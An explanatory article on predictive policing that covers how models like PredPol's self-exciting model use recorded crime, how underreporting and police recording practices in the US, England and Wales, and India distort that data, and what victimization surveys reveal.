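# Recorded crime as training data for predictive policing

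## How crime prediction works and what it is trained on

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crime will occur, or who will commit it or be a victim of it, so that police can act beforehand. The idea took hold in the United States in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on crime forecasting. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* recounts that in 2009 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid seven police agencies to develop models. Delhi Police later built its own system, CMAPS, with India's space agency.

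Developers train all such systems on recorded crimes, meaning the incidents that police have entered in their official records, whatever their source. These records leave out crimes such as burglaries that victims don't report or that officers decline to write up. Streets with many patrols tend to be over-represented because officers come across more crime there. A model trained on these records learns patterns "not about crime, per se, but about how police record crime", according to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). It is a summary of research on drug enforcement in Oakland, California, by HRDAG, a human rights group that specialises in data analysis.

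### Places, people and hot spots

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely, while person-based prediction forecasts who is likely to be an offender or a victim. Chicago's police department tried person-based prediction in 2013 with a Strategic Subjects List. The department listed the people it estimated to be at highest risk of gun violence and referred them to local police. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list.

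Richardson (2019), in *Alarming Bias in Predictive Policing*, disputes the claim some people make that place-based systems are more neutral than person-based ones, because developers build both largely from police data. Place-based systems can also use data about individuals. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, describe a place-based model that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried in 2012. It scored squares of 400 by 400 feet, and its inputs included recent juvenile arrests and the presence of residents on probation or parole.

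Hot spot policing is older than predictive policing. A hot spot is a small area that police select for extra patrol because crime there is high or is expected to be. In a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia, researchers ranked candidate areas by their crime over the previous three years, counting the latest year in full, the year before at half weight and the earliest at a quarter. They took 120 areas, sent patrols to half of them, and kept the selection fixed throughout. Place-based prediction also assumes that future crime will happen where past crime did, but it selects the areas again every day or every shift, using a model that gives extra weight to the last week's crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), which simulates policing in Baltimore, makes a similar distinction. It uses simple density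 maps to represent hot spot policing and a model that gives more weight to recent crimes to represent predictive policing, and both start from the same police records.

### One system, step by step

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe a place-based system in enough detail to trace how it uses data. They used it to direct patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, and tested its forecasts in Kent, England, without sending them to officers. Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol, the company that sold such predictions to police in Los Angeles and other US cities.

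Each time a report of a target crime (in Los Angeles, these were burglary, car theft and theft from a vehicle) entered the police records system, software passed on its date, time, type and address. A second program converted the address to map coordinates and placed the incident in a grid of squares, each 150 metres on a side. The prediction model used only this information, without details of suspects, the narrative of the report, or whether a resident had phoned in the crime or an officer had come across it.

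At four each morning, the program re-estimated the model from the previous 365 days of records and computed a crime rate for every cell. It put the twenty cells with the highest rates on a map, which commanders printed and handed out at roll call. Officers were supposed to use spare time to "get in the box" and could do whatever they judged useful there. Visits lasted about twenty minutes on average. If officers then discovered a new burglary or residents reported one, the report entered the records system and was included in the next morning's estimate.

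The team set some of these values by judgement. They chose 150 metres because that was about the size of a city block in one Los Angeles division, then used that size everywhere. They call the choice of 365 days subjective, though in line with other hot spot studies.

### The self-exciting model

The model that produces the rates is a self-exciting model: each recorded crime raises the predicted rate nearby for a time. Seismologists use the same mathematics for aftershocks. In the simple form that Mohler and colleagues used, the rate in a cell at time *t* is

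λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over all the past crimes in that cell's record.

- λ(t) is the predicted rate, in crimes per day.
- μ is the background rate, the steady level of crime that belongs to the place. It differs from cell to cell.
- tᵢ is the time of past crime *i*, so t − tᵢ is the number of days since it happened.
- θ is the number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off on average. As long as it is below 1, each chain of follow-on crimes dies out by itself.
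- ω is the speed at which the effect fades. The average wait for a follow-on crime is 1/ω days.

The reasoning behind the sum comes from criminology. Crimes cluster in time as well as in space because burglars return to streets where they have succeeded and gang violence provokes retaliation.

Take a cell, A, with a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, or one every hundred days. Let θ be 0.3 and ω be 0.1 per day, which puts the average follow-on burglary ten days after the one that prompted it. (These values are invented for the arithmetic.) The cell has had two recent burglaries, one two days ago and one ten days ago. Each contributes 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, shrunk by its age:

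- two days old: 0.03 × exp(−0.2) = 0.0246
- ten days old: 0.03 × exp(−1) = 0.0110

Adding the background gives cell A a rate of 0.01 + 0.0246 + 0.0110 = 0.0456 burglaries a day, about four and a half times the background rate. Cell B has a background rate of 0.03 and has had no burglary for at least a month, so its old crimes add almost nothing. Today A ranks above B. If a week passes without a new burglary in either cell, A's rate falls to about 0.028 and B moves ahead.

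Now suppose the victim of the more recent burglary in A never called the police. The model's rate for A is then 0.01 + 0.0110 = 0.021, which is lower than B's rate from the start, even though the same two burglaries took place.

Missing records affect the background rate too, because the program estimates it from the same list. It uses a method called expectation-maximization, which starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω and then alternates between two steps. First, it divides each recorded crime between the background and each earlier crime in the cell, in proportion to what each contributed to the rate at that moment. For a new burglary in A today, the shares would be 22% for the background, 54% for the burglary two days ago and 24% for the older one. The program then re-estimates the three parameters from those shares. A cell's background rate, for instance, is the sum of its background shares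 divided by the number of days in the window. The program repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The estimate of μ therefore comes from a year of police records with the bursts smoothed out, and uses no census figures or site surveys.

Both parts of the formula seem to improve its predictions. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) reports a test in which a related model with both parts predicted daily crime better than versions with only fixed hot spots or only the short-lived effect of recent crimes. The test measured accuracy against the historical crime record.

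### Moving averages and density maps

A moving average is a simpler method that divides the number of recorded crimes in a cell over a recent window by the number of days in that window. Over a 30-day window, cell A scores 2/30, or 0.067 a day. It keeps that score for about three weeks, until the older burglary drops out of the window and the score halves, whereas the self-exciting rate falls a little every day. Cell B scores zero because a 30-day average excludes the older crimes from its bad year. A longer window would include them but react more slowly to a new burst. Analysts can soften the cut-off by giving older days gradually less weight, which brings a moving average very close to the self-exciting model. Akpinar and colleagues point out that both then amount to weighted averages of earlier crimes nearby. They also cite a field experiment in Pittsburgh in which a simple moving average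 captured more crime on average than more elaborate models, including self-exciting ones.

Kernel density mapping uses where recorded crimes happened but not when. The analyst places a small smooth hill on the map at the location of each recorded crime and adds up the hills, so the surface is high where many overlap. The analyst chooses the search radius, which sets the width of each hill. In *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008) note that there is no agreed rule for choosing the radius. They mapped past burglaries, street crimes and vehicle thefts in two London boroughs and checked which maps best predicted where police later recorded crimes. Kernel density maps consistently predicted better than those made with the other common techniques, such as shading census areas or drawing ellipses around clusters.

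The methods differ in how a single record affects the prediction. On a density map, a burglary just across the street from cell A also raises the density in A, and it counts the same whether it happened yesterday or eleven months ago, as long as it falls within the period the analyst loaded. In the formula above, a burglary outside A adds nothing to A, while one inside A yesterday adds a great deal. Fuller versions of the self-exciting model also spread the effect to neighbouring areas. A crime missing from the record contributes nothing under any of these methods, so switching methods cannot correct for the omission.

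### Why the order of the cells matters most

Predictive policing directs patrols to the cells with the highest predicted crime rates. In the Foothill division of Los Angeles, the twenty cells marked on the map covered 0.38% of the land, or twenty of roughly 5,300 cells. The cell ranked twenty-first is left unmarked even if its predicted rate is almost the same as that of the twentieth.

Recording errors matter most when they change how cells rank. If police recorded half of the burglaries in every cell, the predicted counts would be far too low, but the order would hardly change and officers would go to much the same places. Uneven recording can change the order. If one cell has ten burglaries a year and police record four, while another has seven and police record six, the second cell ranks higher even though it has fewer burglaries.

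The effect of missing records also depends on how close a cell is to the cut-off. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham (2018), a co-founder of PredPol, observes that a cell far above the cut-off can lose many records and keep its box, while a cell near it can gain or lose its box because of a few. He adds that ordinary variation in crime would move cells near the cut-off in and out of the predictions anyway. That is right for random gaps, but a gap that is always in the same direction, because people on one street seldom call the police, will not average out over the days.

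The model's list of boxes changes slowly, although the forecasts are daily. In the Southwest division, 97% of the model's boxes on a given day appeared again the next day, and 62% were still there thirty days later. For the boxes that a human crime analyst placed, largely by following the latest crimes on the map, the figures were 27% and 3%. The model's stability suggests that most of its boxes were selected because of their background rate, and hence because of the past year's crime records.

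Mohler and colleagues recognise that the task is to rank cells. Their method estimates the rates in all cells at once, so the many cells with little recorded crime affect the estimates that determine which cells rank highest. They suggest using "learning to rank" techniques from search engines, which would train the model directly on how much crime falls inside the flagged cells. This would rank cells by recorded crime more accurately, but it would not fill the gaps in the records.

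### What the records stand in for

Police records include reported incidents, which a victim or witness brought to police attention, and discovered incidents, which officers found themselves, often on patrol. Brantingham lists four ways police may learn of a burglary: someone calls, an officer notices a forced door, an officer catches the burglar in the act, or a traffic stop turns up stolen goods. Only the call makes it a reported incident. He expects records of most property crime to come mainly from calls, and records of drug offences to come mainly from police discovery.

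The mix of sources in the crime data matters to the argument over bias, and vendors have cited it in their defence. PredPol has stated that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, have stated that their crime data come from victims' reports. This reply has force against critics who model drug arrests, but it does not show that victims report crime evenly, and Akpinar and colleagues note that the vendors do not claim this.

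Crime prediction models are trained to predict recorded crime in place of crime itself, which makes recorded crime a proxy label. According to *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), PredPol predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, not where crime will happen.

Accuracy tests have the same problem because they also rely on reported crime. In the Los Angeles and Kent trials, a prediction counted as correct if a reported crime occurred inside the predicted box. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims under-report all the crime types in the study, but argue that the model and the analysts faced the same under-reporting. The comparison is fair if the unreported crimes are spread evenly. If they are not, a method that favours streets where people readily call the police will score better than one that favours streets where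 they do not, even when both correctly predict the same amount of crime.

Patrols can then change the label itself. In a feedback loop, predictions direct patrols, patrols produce records, and those records train the next predictions. Incidents that officers discover themselves drive the loop most directly, since officers can discover crime only where they are. Deterrence has the opposite effect, because a patrol that scares off a burglar leaves one fewer record and lowers the cell's predicted rate. The formula includes the times of past crimes but not where officers were, so it accounts for neither effect. A cell with no records gets the same low rate whether it was peaceful, well guarded or unpatrolled. Mohler and colleagues say future models may need to include patrol times and locations.

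## How a crime becomes a police record, and what surveys show is missing

A cell on the map may have few records because few crimes happened there, or because some of the crimes that did happen never reached the police database.

### From the event to the record

Suppose a thief breaks into a garden shed on a Tuesday night and takes a bicycle. The owner first has to notice the theft. If she does not open the shed until Saturday, she can only tell the police that it happened some time in the past four days, but the self-exciting model needs a date and time.

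Then she has to decide whether to call the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) lists common reasons why victims don't: they fear reprisal, don't want to get the offender into trouble, think the police would not or could not help, or consider the matter private or trivial. A neighbour who saw the thief might call instead.

If someone does call, a crime record still depends on the police accepting that a crime took place. They may log the call as an incident and close it without opening a crime record. They may also open a record and cancel it later, which is legitimate if new evidence shows that there was no crime.

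Police must also classify the crime. The Los Angeles model used only burglary, car theft and theft from a vehicle, so the shed break-in would enter its data if an officer recorded it as a burglary but not as a simple theft. New guidance on classification can also change the number of recorded crimes. In April 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, clarified to police forces that stealing from a shop while using or threatening violence against staff counts as robbery. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), in its October 2026 bulletin *Crime in England and Wales*, says this contributed to a 67% rise in recorded robberies of businesses in the year to June 2026. A model trained on those records could predict more robberies around shops even if thieves' behaviour had not changed.

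Finally, the record needs a location and must arrive in time. If software cannot match an address to the map, it cannot assign the crime to a cell. Delays are also common. HMICFRS, the official inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, reported in *How effectively do the police record crime?* (2025) that those forces recorded 78.1% of crimes within 24 hours. If police in Los Angeles entered a burglary four days late, it would be missing from about four of the daily maps, on the days when the formula would have given it the most weight.

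### The arithmetic of missing records

For one type of crime, in one area, over one year, the expected number of records is

R = C × p × q + D

- R is the number of recorded crimes.
- C is the number of crimes that happened.
- p is the reporting rate, the share of crimes that victims or witnesses report to police.
- q is the recording rate, the share of reported crimes that police enter in their records.
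- D is the number of discovered incidents that police record.

In an invented example, two neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside, are the same size. Eastside has 200 burglaries a year. Victims report 50% of them, police record 95% of those reports, and officers discover three more burglaries themselves. Westside has 250 burglaries a year. Victims report 36% of them, police record 90% of those reports, and officers also discover three more.

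- Eastside: 200 × 0.50 × 0.95 + 3 = 98 records
- Westside: 250 × 0.36 × 0.90 + 3 = 84 records

Westside has 25% more burglaries than Eastside but 14% fewer records. If the share of Westside burglaries reported to the police rose to 43%, Westside would have about 100 records, more than Eastside, with no change in crime.

D is usually small for burglary but makes up nearly all the records of drug possession, where p is close to zero. The formula does not account for police sometimes recording crimes that did not happen, or that the rules did not require them to record. It also leaves out the link between p and q, which both tend to be higher for serious crimes.

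### How a survey estimates the missing part

Police know R, but they cannot work out C or p from their own files. A victimization survey estimates both by asking the public directly. The largest in the United States is the National Crime Victimization Survey, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) runs for the Department of Justice. Interviewers contact a random sample of households and ask everyone aged 12 or over about crimes in the previous six months. For each incident, they ask whether the police found out. Statisticians then weight the answers so that the sample matches the national population.

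For 2024, Tapp and Coen estimate 12.0 break-ins per 1,000 households, which include burglary and trespassing in buildings. Police learned of 4.9 of them, a reporting rate of 41%, and did not learn of 7.0. The survey defines this rate slightly more broadly than p in the formula, because it includes crimes where officers were already at the scene.

| Offence | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
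|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| All violent crime | 45% | 48% |
| All property crime | 30% | 30% |

Aggravated assaults are those that involve a weapon or serious injury, and simple assaults are the rest.

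The figures for property crime barely changed between the two years. If victims in Los Angeles reported crimes at the national rates, a car theft was nearly twice as likely as a burglary to be reported to the police, and so to enter the prediction model. The data would then overstate crime on streets where thieves take cars relative to streets where they break into houses.

The large changes in the figures for robbery and rape are weak evidence of a real shift in reporting. Both are statistically significant by the usual test, but victims are unlikely to have changed their habits so sharply in a year. In 2018 the figures were 63% for robbery and 25% for rape. BJS was also testing a new questionnaire in 2024, so it gave the old one to only about half the usual sample, or 109,341 people. At 2.2 robberies per 1,000 people, that sample would contain at most about 240 robberies, and fewer rapes.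 Combining several years gives a better estimate of the reporting rate for these crimes than using any single year.

BJS switched fully to the new questionnaire in January 2025. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) puts violent crime at 25.7 per 1,000 people and property crime at 111.2 per 1,000 households, but does not give the share that victims reported to police.

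### Who calls the police

The victim's age makes one of the clearest differences to whether police learn of a crime. In 2024, police learned of 22% of violent crimes against victims aged 12 to 17, compared with 58% of those against victims aged 35 to 49. The gap was similar in 2023. The streets around a secondary school may therefore have many more assaults than police have recorded.

Reporting also rises with severity. Tapp and Coen put it at 60% for violent crimes that caused an injury, 70% for those with a weapon and 75% for those with a gun. Akpinar and colleagues summarise research showing that reporting is also more common when a third party is present. Training data on violent crime is therefore more complete for shootings than for fist fights. Police may not mind this, since they would probably give shootings priority anyway.

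Differences in reporting between male and female victims are small and inconsistent. Akpinar and colleagues cite earlier work in which crimes against women were more likely to reach the police, but in the 2024 survey, 46% of violent crimes against female victims were reported, compared with 50% for male victims. Reporting also shows no steady pattern by income. People in households earning under $25,000 had 39% of violent crimes against them reported in 2023, below the national average, and 56% in 2024, above it.

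Many people expect reporting to be lowest in Black neighbourhoods, where trust in the police is often low. The survey evidence does not bear this out. In 2024 police learned of 51% of violent crimes against Black victims, 48% against white victims, 48% against Hispanic victims and 40% against Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander victims. In 2023 the gap between Black and white victims was wider, at 56% to 42%. Akpinar and colleagues also cite a study of assaults by Min Xie and Janet Lauritsen, in which reporting was highest, at 44%, when both the offender and the victim were Black. For the other racial pairings it was between 25% and 33%. (These percentages are lower than the national ones partly because the study left out assaults that outsiders reported.)

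Victims in poor neighbourhoods do not consistently report crime less often. Akpinar and colleagues describe research that found a link between neighbourhood disadvantage and reporting for simple assault, but not for robbery or aggravated assault.

Differences in how often victims report crime complicate the usual account of bias in crime data. If victims in a mostly Black neighbourhood report more of their assaults than victims elsewhere, a model trained on the more complete records will send more patrols there than to another neighbourhood with the same number of assaults. If they report fewer, the model will underestimate the violence they suffer. National evidence leans towards Black victims reporting more of their assaults, but it describes people rather than neighbourhoods, and a particular district may well differ.

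Xie, Ortiz Solis and Chauhan (2024), in *Declines in victims calling the police in 21st-century America*, note that research has found that US victims have notified the police less often in recent decades. So a reporting rate measured ten years ago may be a poor guide to the records a model uses today.

### Does police violence reduce calls?

Police misconduct may be one cause of uneven reporting, but researchers disagree about its effect. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) examines emergency calls in Milwaukee, where a newspaper revealed in 2005 that off-duty white officers had beaten an unarmed Black man, Frank Jude. The study estimates that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls as a result, and that calls fell especially sharply in Black neighbourhoods.

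Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reanalysed the Milwaukee data and found that the fall in 911 calls was no longer statistically significant without one unusual week at the end of the series. The original researchers published a reply defending their conclusion.

Call counts can also fall because crime has fallen, which makes them a weak measure of people's willingness to report. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2021), in *Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement*, therefore compared emergency calls with gunshots detected by acoustic sensors in eight US cities. Calls per gunshot dropped sharply after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. This is better evidence that police violence can suppress reporting, at least after a nationally known case. However, the drop occurred in both white and non-white neighbourhoods.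 A fall of the same size everywhere would shrink the records but barely change how cells rank by recorded crime.

### England and Wales: survey and police figures side by side

In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, interviewers ask people aged 16 and over about crimes in the past year. The ONS uses their answers to estimate that there were 9.7 million crimes in the year to June 2026, excluding sexual offences and some other crimes that it measures separately. More than half were fraud or computer misuse, and most of those have no location that a patrol could usefully visit.

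The ONS also publishes police figures, and it is tempting to subtract one from the other to find the missing crimes:

| Offence, year to June 2026 | Survey estimate | Police records |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 2.7 million | 1.6 million |
| Criminal damage | 656,000 | 435,000 |
| Violence, with or without injury | 939,000 | 1.34 million |
| Robbery | 54,000 | 88,000 |

For violence and robbery, police record more crimes than the survey estimates, partly because the two sources cover different victims. Police records include crimes against children, tourists and businesses, which the survey excludes, and about a third of recorded thefts are shoplifting. The survey also misses a lot of domestic violence because victims may not tell an interviewer about it. For robbery, the ONS prefers the police figures because so few survey respondents have been robbed that the estimate jumps from year to year.

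Researchers therefore need to compare figures that cover the same crimes, or use what victims say about whether the police were told. In an article for CREST, a British centre for security research, Buil-Gil and colleagues put the share of crimes unknown to the police at up to 67% for criminal damage, 63% for personal property offences and 61% for threats. They add that a crime map is accurate only if this share is the same everywhere, but that the share varies between cities and neighbourhoods.

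### Audits of police recording

Victims can say whether they called the police, but they often do not know what the police wrote down. To measure the recording rate, auditors have to check reports that reached the police against crime records. The police inspectorate, then called HMIC, did this for more than 8,000 reports of crime across all 43 forces in England and Wales, according to its announcement, *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*.

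HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) estimated that police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The auditors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 that concerned rape. Wrong cancellations affect the overall count less than failures to record, since police cancelled only 3.1% of recorded crimes. Police were much better at classification, with the right offence on 96% of the records that the auditors checked.

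HMIC mainly blamed weak supervision and officers' poor knowledge of the rules. Some forces investigated reports before recording them as crimes. The rules at the time allowed up to 72 hours to record a crime, and HMIC wanted that delay abolished. HMIC also looked for deliberate manipulation to meet performance targets and found little firm evidence of it, though several forces accepted that pressure from targets had distorted their recording in the past. Akpinar and colleagues cite documented cases in the United States in which police discouraged victims from filing complaints in order to keep serious crime figures down.

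Recording has improved a lot since 2014. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation reports an estimated recording rate of 80.5% in 2014, plus or minus 2 points, and 92.4% in the inspections of 2021 to 2022. HMICFRS puts the rate at 94.8% for 2023–25, with 93.6% for violence and 95.9% for sexual offences. It still estimates that forces leave about 285,000 reported crimes a year unrecorded. It also found that 2.3% of crime records were unnecessary, some of them because officers had recorded a crime just in case.

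Better recording can look like more crime. If victims reported the same number of violent crimes throughout, the rise in the recording rate from 67% to 94% would increase recorded violence by 40%. The ONS attributes most of the large increases in recorded violence since 2015 to improved recording. This does little harm to a prediction model if every police station in the city improves at the same time, but if one station improves before the others, its cells move up the ranking.

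The inspectors' figures do not show how often that happens, because they compare whole forces. The worst force in 2021–25 recorded 86.4% of reported crimes and the best 98.1%. A place-based system usually works inside one force, so differences in recording between stations or types of crime matter more. On types of crime, HMICFRS found that police had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in cases they had closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person. Half of the missing crimes were harassment. Streets with long-running disputes between neighbours could therefore look much calmer in the crime data than in the call logs.

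For ordinary property crime, underreporting is now probably a larger problem than police failure to record reports. Purely as an illustration, combining the US reporting rate for break-ins with the English recording rate gives 0.41 × 0.95 = 0.39. Of every 100 break-ins, 59 would be missing from police records because nobody told the police, and two more because the police did not record them.

### What the surveys miss

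Surveys can measure reporting for a whole country, but they sample too few households to measure it for a street. Interviewers for the US survey normally reach about 150,000 households, or roughly one in 890, so a 150-metre cell with 100 homes would contain, on average, about 0.11 sampled households. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal victimization statistics for the 22 largest U.S. states now available* (2025) announces estimates for only 22 states, and each estimate combines three years of interviews. Bogotá's survey is a rare exception that gives rates for each city district.

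National reporting rates are little help in ranking neighbourhoods. Dividing the recorded crime counts for Eastside and Westside by the same rate would raise both totals by the same proportion, so Eastside would still come first. Correcting the order would require a separate rate for each neighbourhood.

Surveys also depend on memory. People forget minor crimes, or remember them but place them in the wrong month, and the wording of the questions affects how much they recall. In 2024 BJS used an old and a new questionnaire and divided its sample between them at random, so the two halves should have suffered about the same amount of crime. Excluding vandalism, which only the new version counts, the estimate was 98 property crimes per 1,000 households with the old questionnaire and about 128 with the new one. Changing the questionnaire therefore raised the estimate of C by some 30%.

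Many people also decline to take part. In 2025, 53% of eligible US households completed interviews, and within those households 78% of eligible people did. A government funding lapse also stopped interviews in October and November, so statisticians gave extra weight to the other months. Weighting can correct for the age or sex of people who refuse, but not fully for their attitudes. If people who avoid the police also avoid government interviewers, the survey will overstate the reporting rate, especially where such people are common.

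Surveys miss crimes that leave no victim to interview, such as murder. The English survey also leaves out drug possession and crimes against businesses, and its sample excludes people in care homes, prisons and student halls. For shoplifting, the ONS says only that reporting rates are very low and that police are encouraging shops to report every incident. If only some shops do so, recorded crime will rise at those shops even if shoplifting does not.

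The last difficulty is that surveys sample people where they live, while a prediction model needs data on where crimes happened. Someone who lives in a suburb may have a phone stolen outside a city-centre bar. If analysts sort the answers by home address, they will count both the theft and the victim's decision not to call the police towards the suburb. The cell with the bar may have hardly any residents to interview, even if it has more thefts than any other cell in the city.

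## How India registers and counts crime

Police in England and Wales now record about 95% of the crimes that people report to them. Household surveys suggest that police in Indian cities record a far smaller share, at least for theft.

### From complaint to case

Indian law divides offences into cognizable ones, for which police may arrest a suspect without a warrant, and non-cognizable ones, which are usually less serious. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *India*, a 2025 research note on Indian police procedure, gives murder, rape, kidnapping and theft as examples of cognizable offences. Police open a case for a cognizable offence by writing a First Information Report, or FIR. They cannot investigate a non-cognizable offence unless a magistrate orders it.

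Suppose a thief takes a man's phone in a Delhi market. If the man calls the emergency number, the control room logs the call and may send officers, but the call does not open a case. (Delhi's prediction system, CMAPS, uses such calls.) India's Bureau of Police Research and Development advises people who report a crime by telephone to go to the station afterwards and register a First Information Report (FIR). At the station, the man describes the theft to the duty officer, including its date, time and place. The officer writes the account down and reads it back, and the man signs it and takes a free copy. The FIR then gets a number and a registration date.

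The officer may instead treat the complaint as non-cognizable. It then goes into a station book called the General Diary, as the board's earlier *Responses to Information Requests* explain, and the officer refers the man to a magistrate. Or the officer may write nothing. Only crimes with an FIR enter the national statistics, so in India the recording rate, q in the formula for missing records, is the share of reported crimes that end in an FIR.

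The criminal procedure code requires officers to register an FIR whenever they receive information about a cognizable offence. The Supreme Court held in *Lalita Kumari v. Government of Uttar Pradesh* that this duty is mandatory, according to Legal Service India, a legal information site. In 2013 Parliament made it a crime for officers to refuse complaints of certain offences against women, according to *Much crime unreported in Indian cities, sexual harassment complaints ignored* in The Morung Express.

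### Why stations still turn people away

The same police research bureau commissioned the Tata Institute of Social Sciences (TISS) in Mumbai to find out why so many complaints never become FIRs. NewsClick's *Why People Are Afraid To Approach The Police To Report Crimes* summarises the results. The researchers questioned 506 people in six states, including Delhi. Of these, 207 were complainants and the rest were police personnel and activists.

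Officers told the researchers that stations suppress cases, which police call "burking". Superiors judge officers partly by the crime figures, so each new FIR makes a station look worse. One senior officer said that when he headed a district's police, he told every station to register all cognizable crimes, and recorded crime rose fourfold within a few months. Crime itself is very unlikely to have quadrupled in that time. The officer's seniors reprimanded him and warned him not to do it again if he wanted a smooth career.

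Officers also refuse because of their workload, since every FIR leads to an investigation. In March 2017 the home ministry counted 549,025 vacant police posts across the country. Factly's *What does a higher Crime rate in states like Delhi & Kerala mean* lists further reasons from the TISS study, including corruption, false complaints and interference by influential people. Few complainants know the distinction between cognizable and non-cognizable offences, and officers exploit this to turn a serious complaint into a minor one.

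More than 75% of those questioned thought that police treated complainants badly, and this view was especially common among women and people from marginalised groups. Police took no known action on 32% of reports from Muslim complainants. That figure cannot show discrimination without the equivalent for other complainants. However, some duty officers told the researchers that caste, wealth and influence affect how police treat people. If so, recording rates will differ between neighbourhoods as well as between stations.

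The TISS researchers also feared that police register less than 10% of all crime. This figure is closer to a guess than a measurement, because data from people who have already approached the police cannot show how many victims never did.

### What the 2024 codes changed

On 1 July 2024, three new codes replaced India's penal code, criminal procedure code and evidence law. The new procedure code lets people report any cognizable offence electronically. Previously, only some states accepted online FIRs, and only for some offences, such as thefts by unknown people. An online complaint becomes an FIR only if the person signs it within three days. Legal Shots, an Indian law firm, interprets this as requiring a visit to the station. On that reading, a victim who files online but never visits the station would leave no FIR.

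The new code also gives a legal basis to the "Zero FIR", which a victim can register at any police station, wherever the crime took place. That station transfers the case to the one responsible for the area, which registers it again under its own number. This should help people whom a station would otherwise have sent elsewhere. However, analysts who don't remove the original entry could count one theft twice, the first time in the wrong part of the city.

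Another provision may delay or prevent records. For offences punishable by at least three but less than seven years in prison, a station may take up to 14 days to check whether there is a case to pursue, if a senior officer agrees. A burglary that enters the data two weeks late has already lost much of its influence on a self-exciting model.

### From the station to the national total

Police stations enter their first information reports (FIRs) in a shared digital system. Each state's crime records bureau checks the data and sends them to the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), which has published a national report, *Crime in India*, since 1953. The Centre for Economic Data and Analysis (CEDA) at Ashoka University describes this process in *What India's 2024 crime statistics reveal (and miss) about violence against women*.

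Under the principal offence rule, when an FIR lists several offences, the NCRB counts only the one with the heaviest maximum punishment. In December 2012, a group of men raped a 23-year-old student on a moving bus in Delhi and injured her so badly that she died. The case led to nationwide protests and a new law on sexual violence, but it is not in the national count of rapes for that year. Murder carries the death penalty, so the NCRB counted the case only as a murder. A deputy director of the bureau confirmed this to The Hindu, which published *India officially undercounts all crimes including rape* (2013). The 2012 edition of the bureau's report listed four disclaimers and four limitations but did not mention the rule, and several legal scholars who used the data were unaware of it. The NCRB now lists the rule among the report's limitations, as the People's Archive of Rural India's *Crime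 in India 2022* notes.

The rule removes lesser offences from their own categories without changing the total number of cases. If a station registers ten FIRs for break-ins, and in two of them the burglar also killed someone, the national tables will show eight break-ins and two murders. The Hindu considered the overall undercount impossible to estimate.

The original FIR lists every charge, so developers of a prediction system can avoid this undercount by keeping all the charges in each case instead of only the most serious one.

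### Why recorded crime fell in 2024

The NCRB released *Crime in India 2024* on 6 May 2026. Police across India registered about 5.89 million cases in 2024, 6% fewer than in 2023, and the rate fell from 448.3 to 418.9 per 100,000 people. These figures come from Rediff's *Why Overall Crime Rate In India Dipped In 2024* (2026) and The Wire, an Indian news site. The third row of the table below shows the total without "hurt", the Indian legal term for causing bodily pain or injury.

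| Registered cases | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offences | 6.24 million | 5.89 million | −6% |
| Hurt | 636,000 | 441,000 | −31% |
| All offences except hurt | 5.61 million | 5.44 million | −3% |
| Kidnapping and abduction | 114,000 | 96,000 | −15% |
| Murder | 27,700 | 27,000 | −2% |
| Crimes against women | 448,000 | 442,000 | −1.5% |
| Cybercrime | 86,000 | 102,000 | +18% |

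The drop in hurt cases makes up about 55% of the total fall. The NCRB says this drop may be due to the new penal code, which merged some sections on hurt and made simple hurt non-cognizable. A person who suffers a minor assault can still complain, but police no longer open an FIR for it. The code applied only from July, so recorded hurt could fall again in 2025, the code's first full year. Excluding hurt, recorded crime fell by about 3%, close to the fall in murder, which is much harder to leave out of the records.

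In June 2026, SBI Research, part of the State Bank of India, instead attributed the decline in conventional crime to public investment, surveillance and digitisation, according to IANS's *India records 6 pc decline in cognisable crimes in 2024* (2026). It found that a 1% increase in public capital spending per person was associated with a crime rate about 0.36% lower. It also argued that digital payments and electronic road tolls leave trails that make offenders easier to catch.

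The evidence that cameras reduce crime is weak. According to Open Magazine's *India's Crime Rate Falls 6%*, SBI found a correlation of −0.148 between the number of cameras in an area and the change in crime from 2022 to 2024. Squaring that figure shows that camera numbers account for about 2% of the variation. Cameras could also raise recorded crime by helping police discover unreported offences. Investment and surveillance may have prevented some crimes, but SBI's correlations use registered cases, so they cannot separate prevention from changes in registration.

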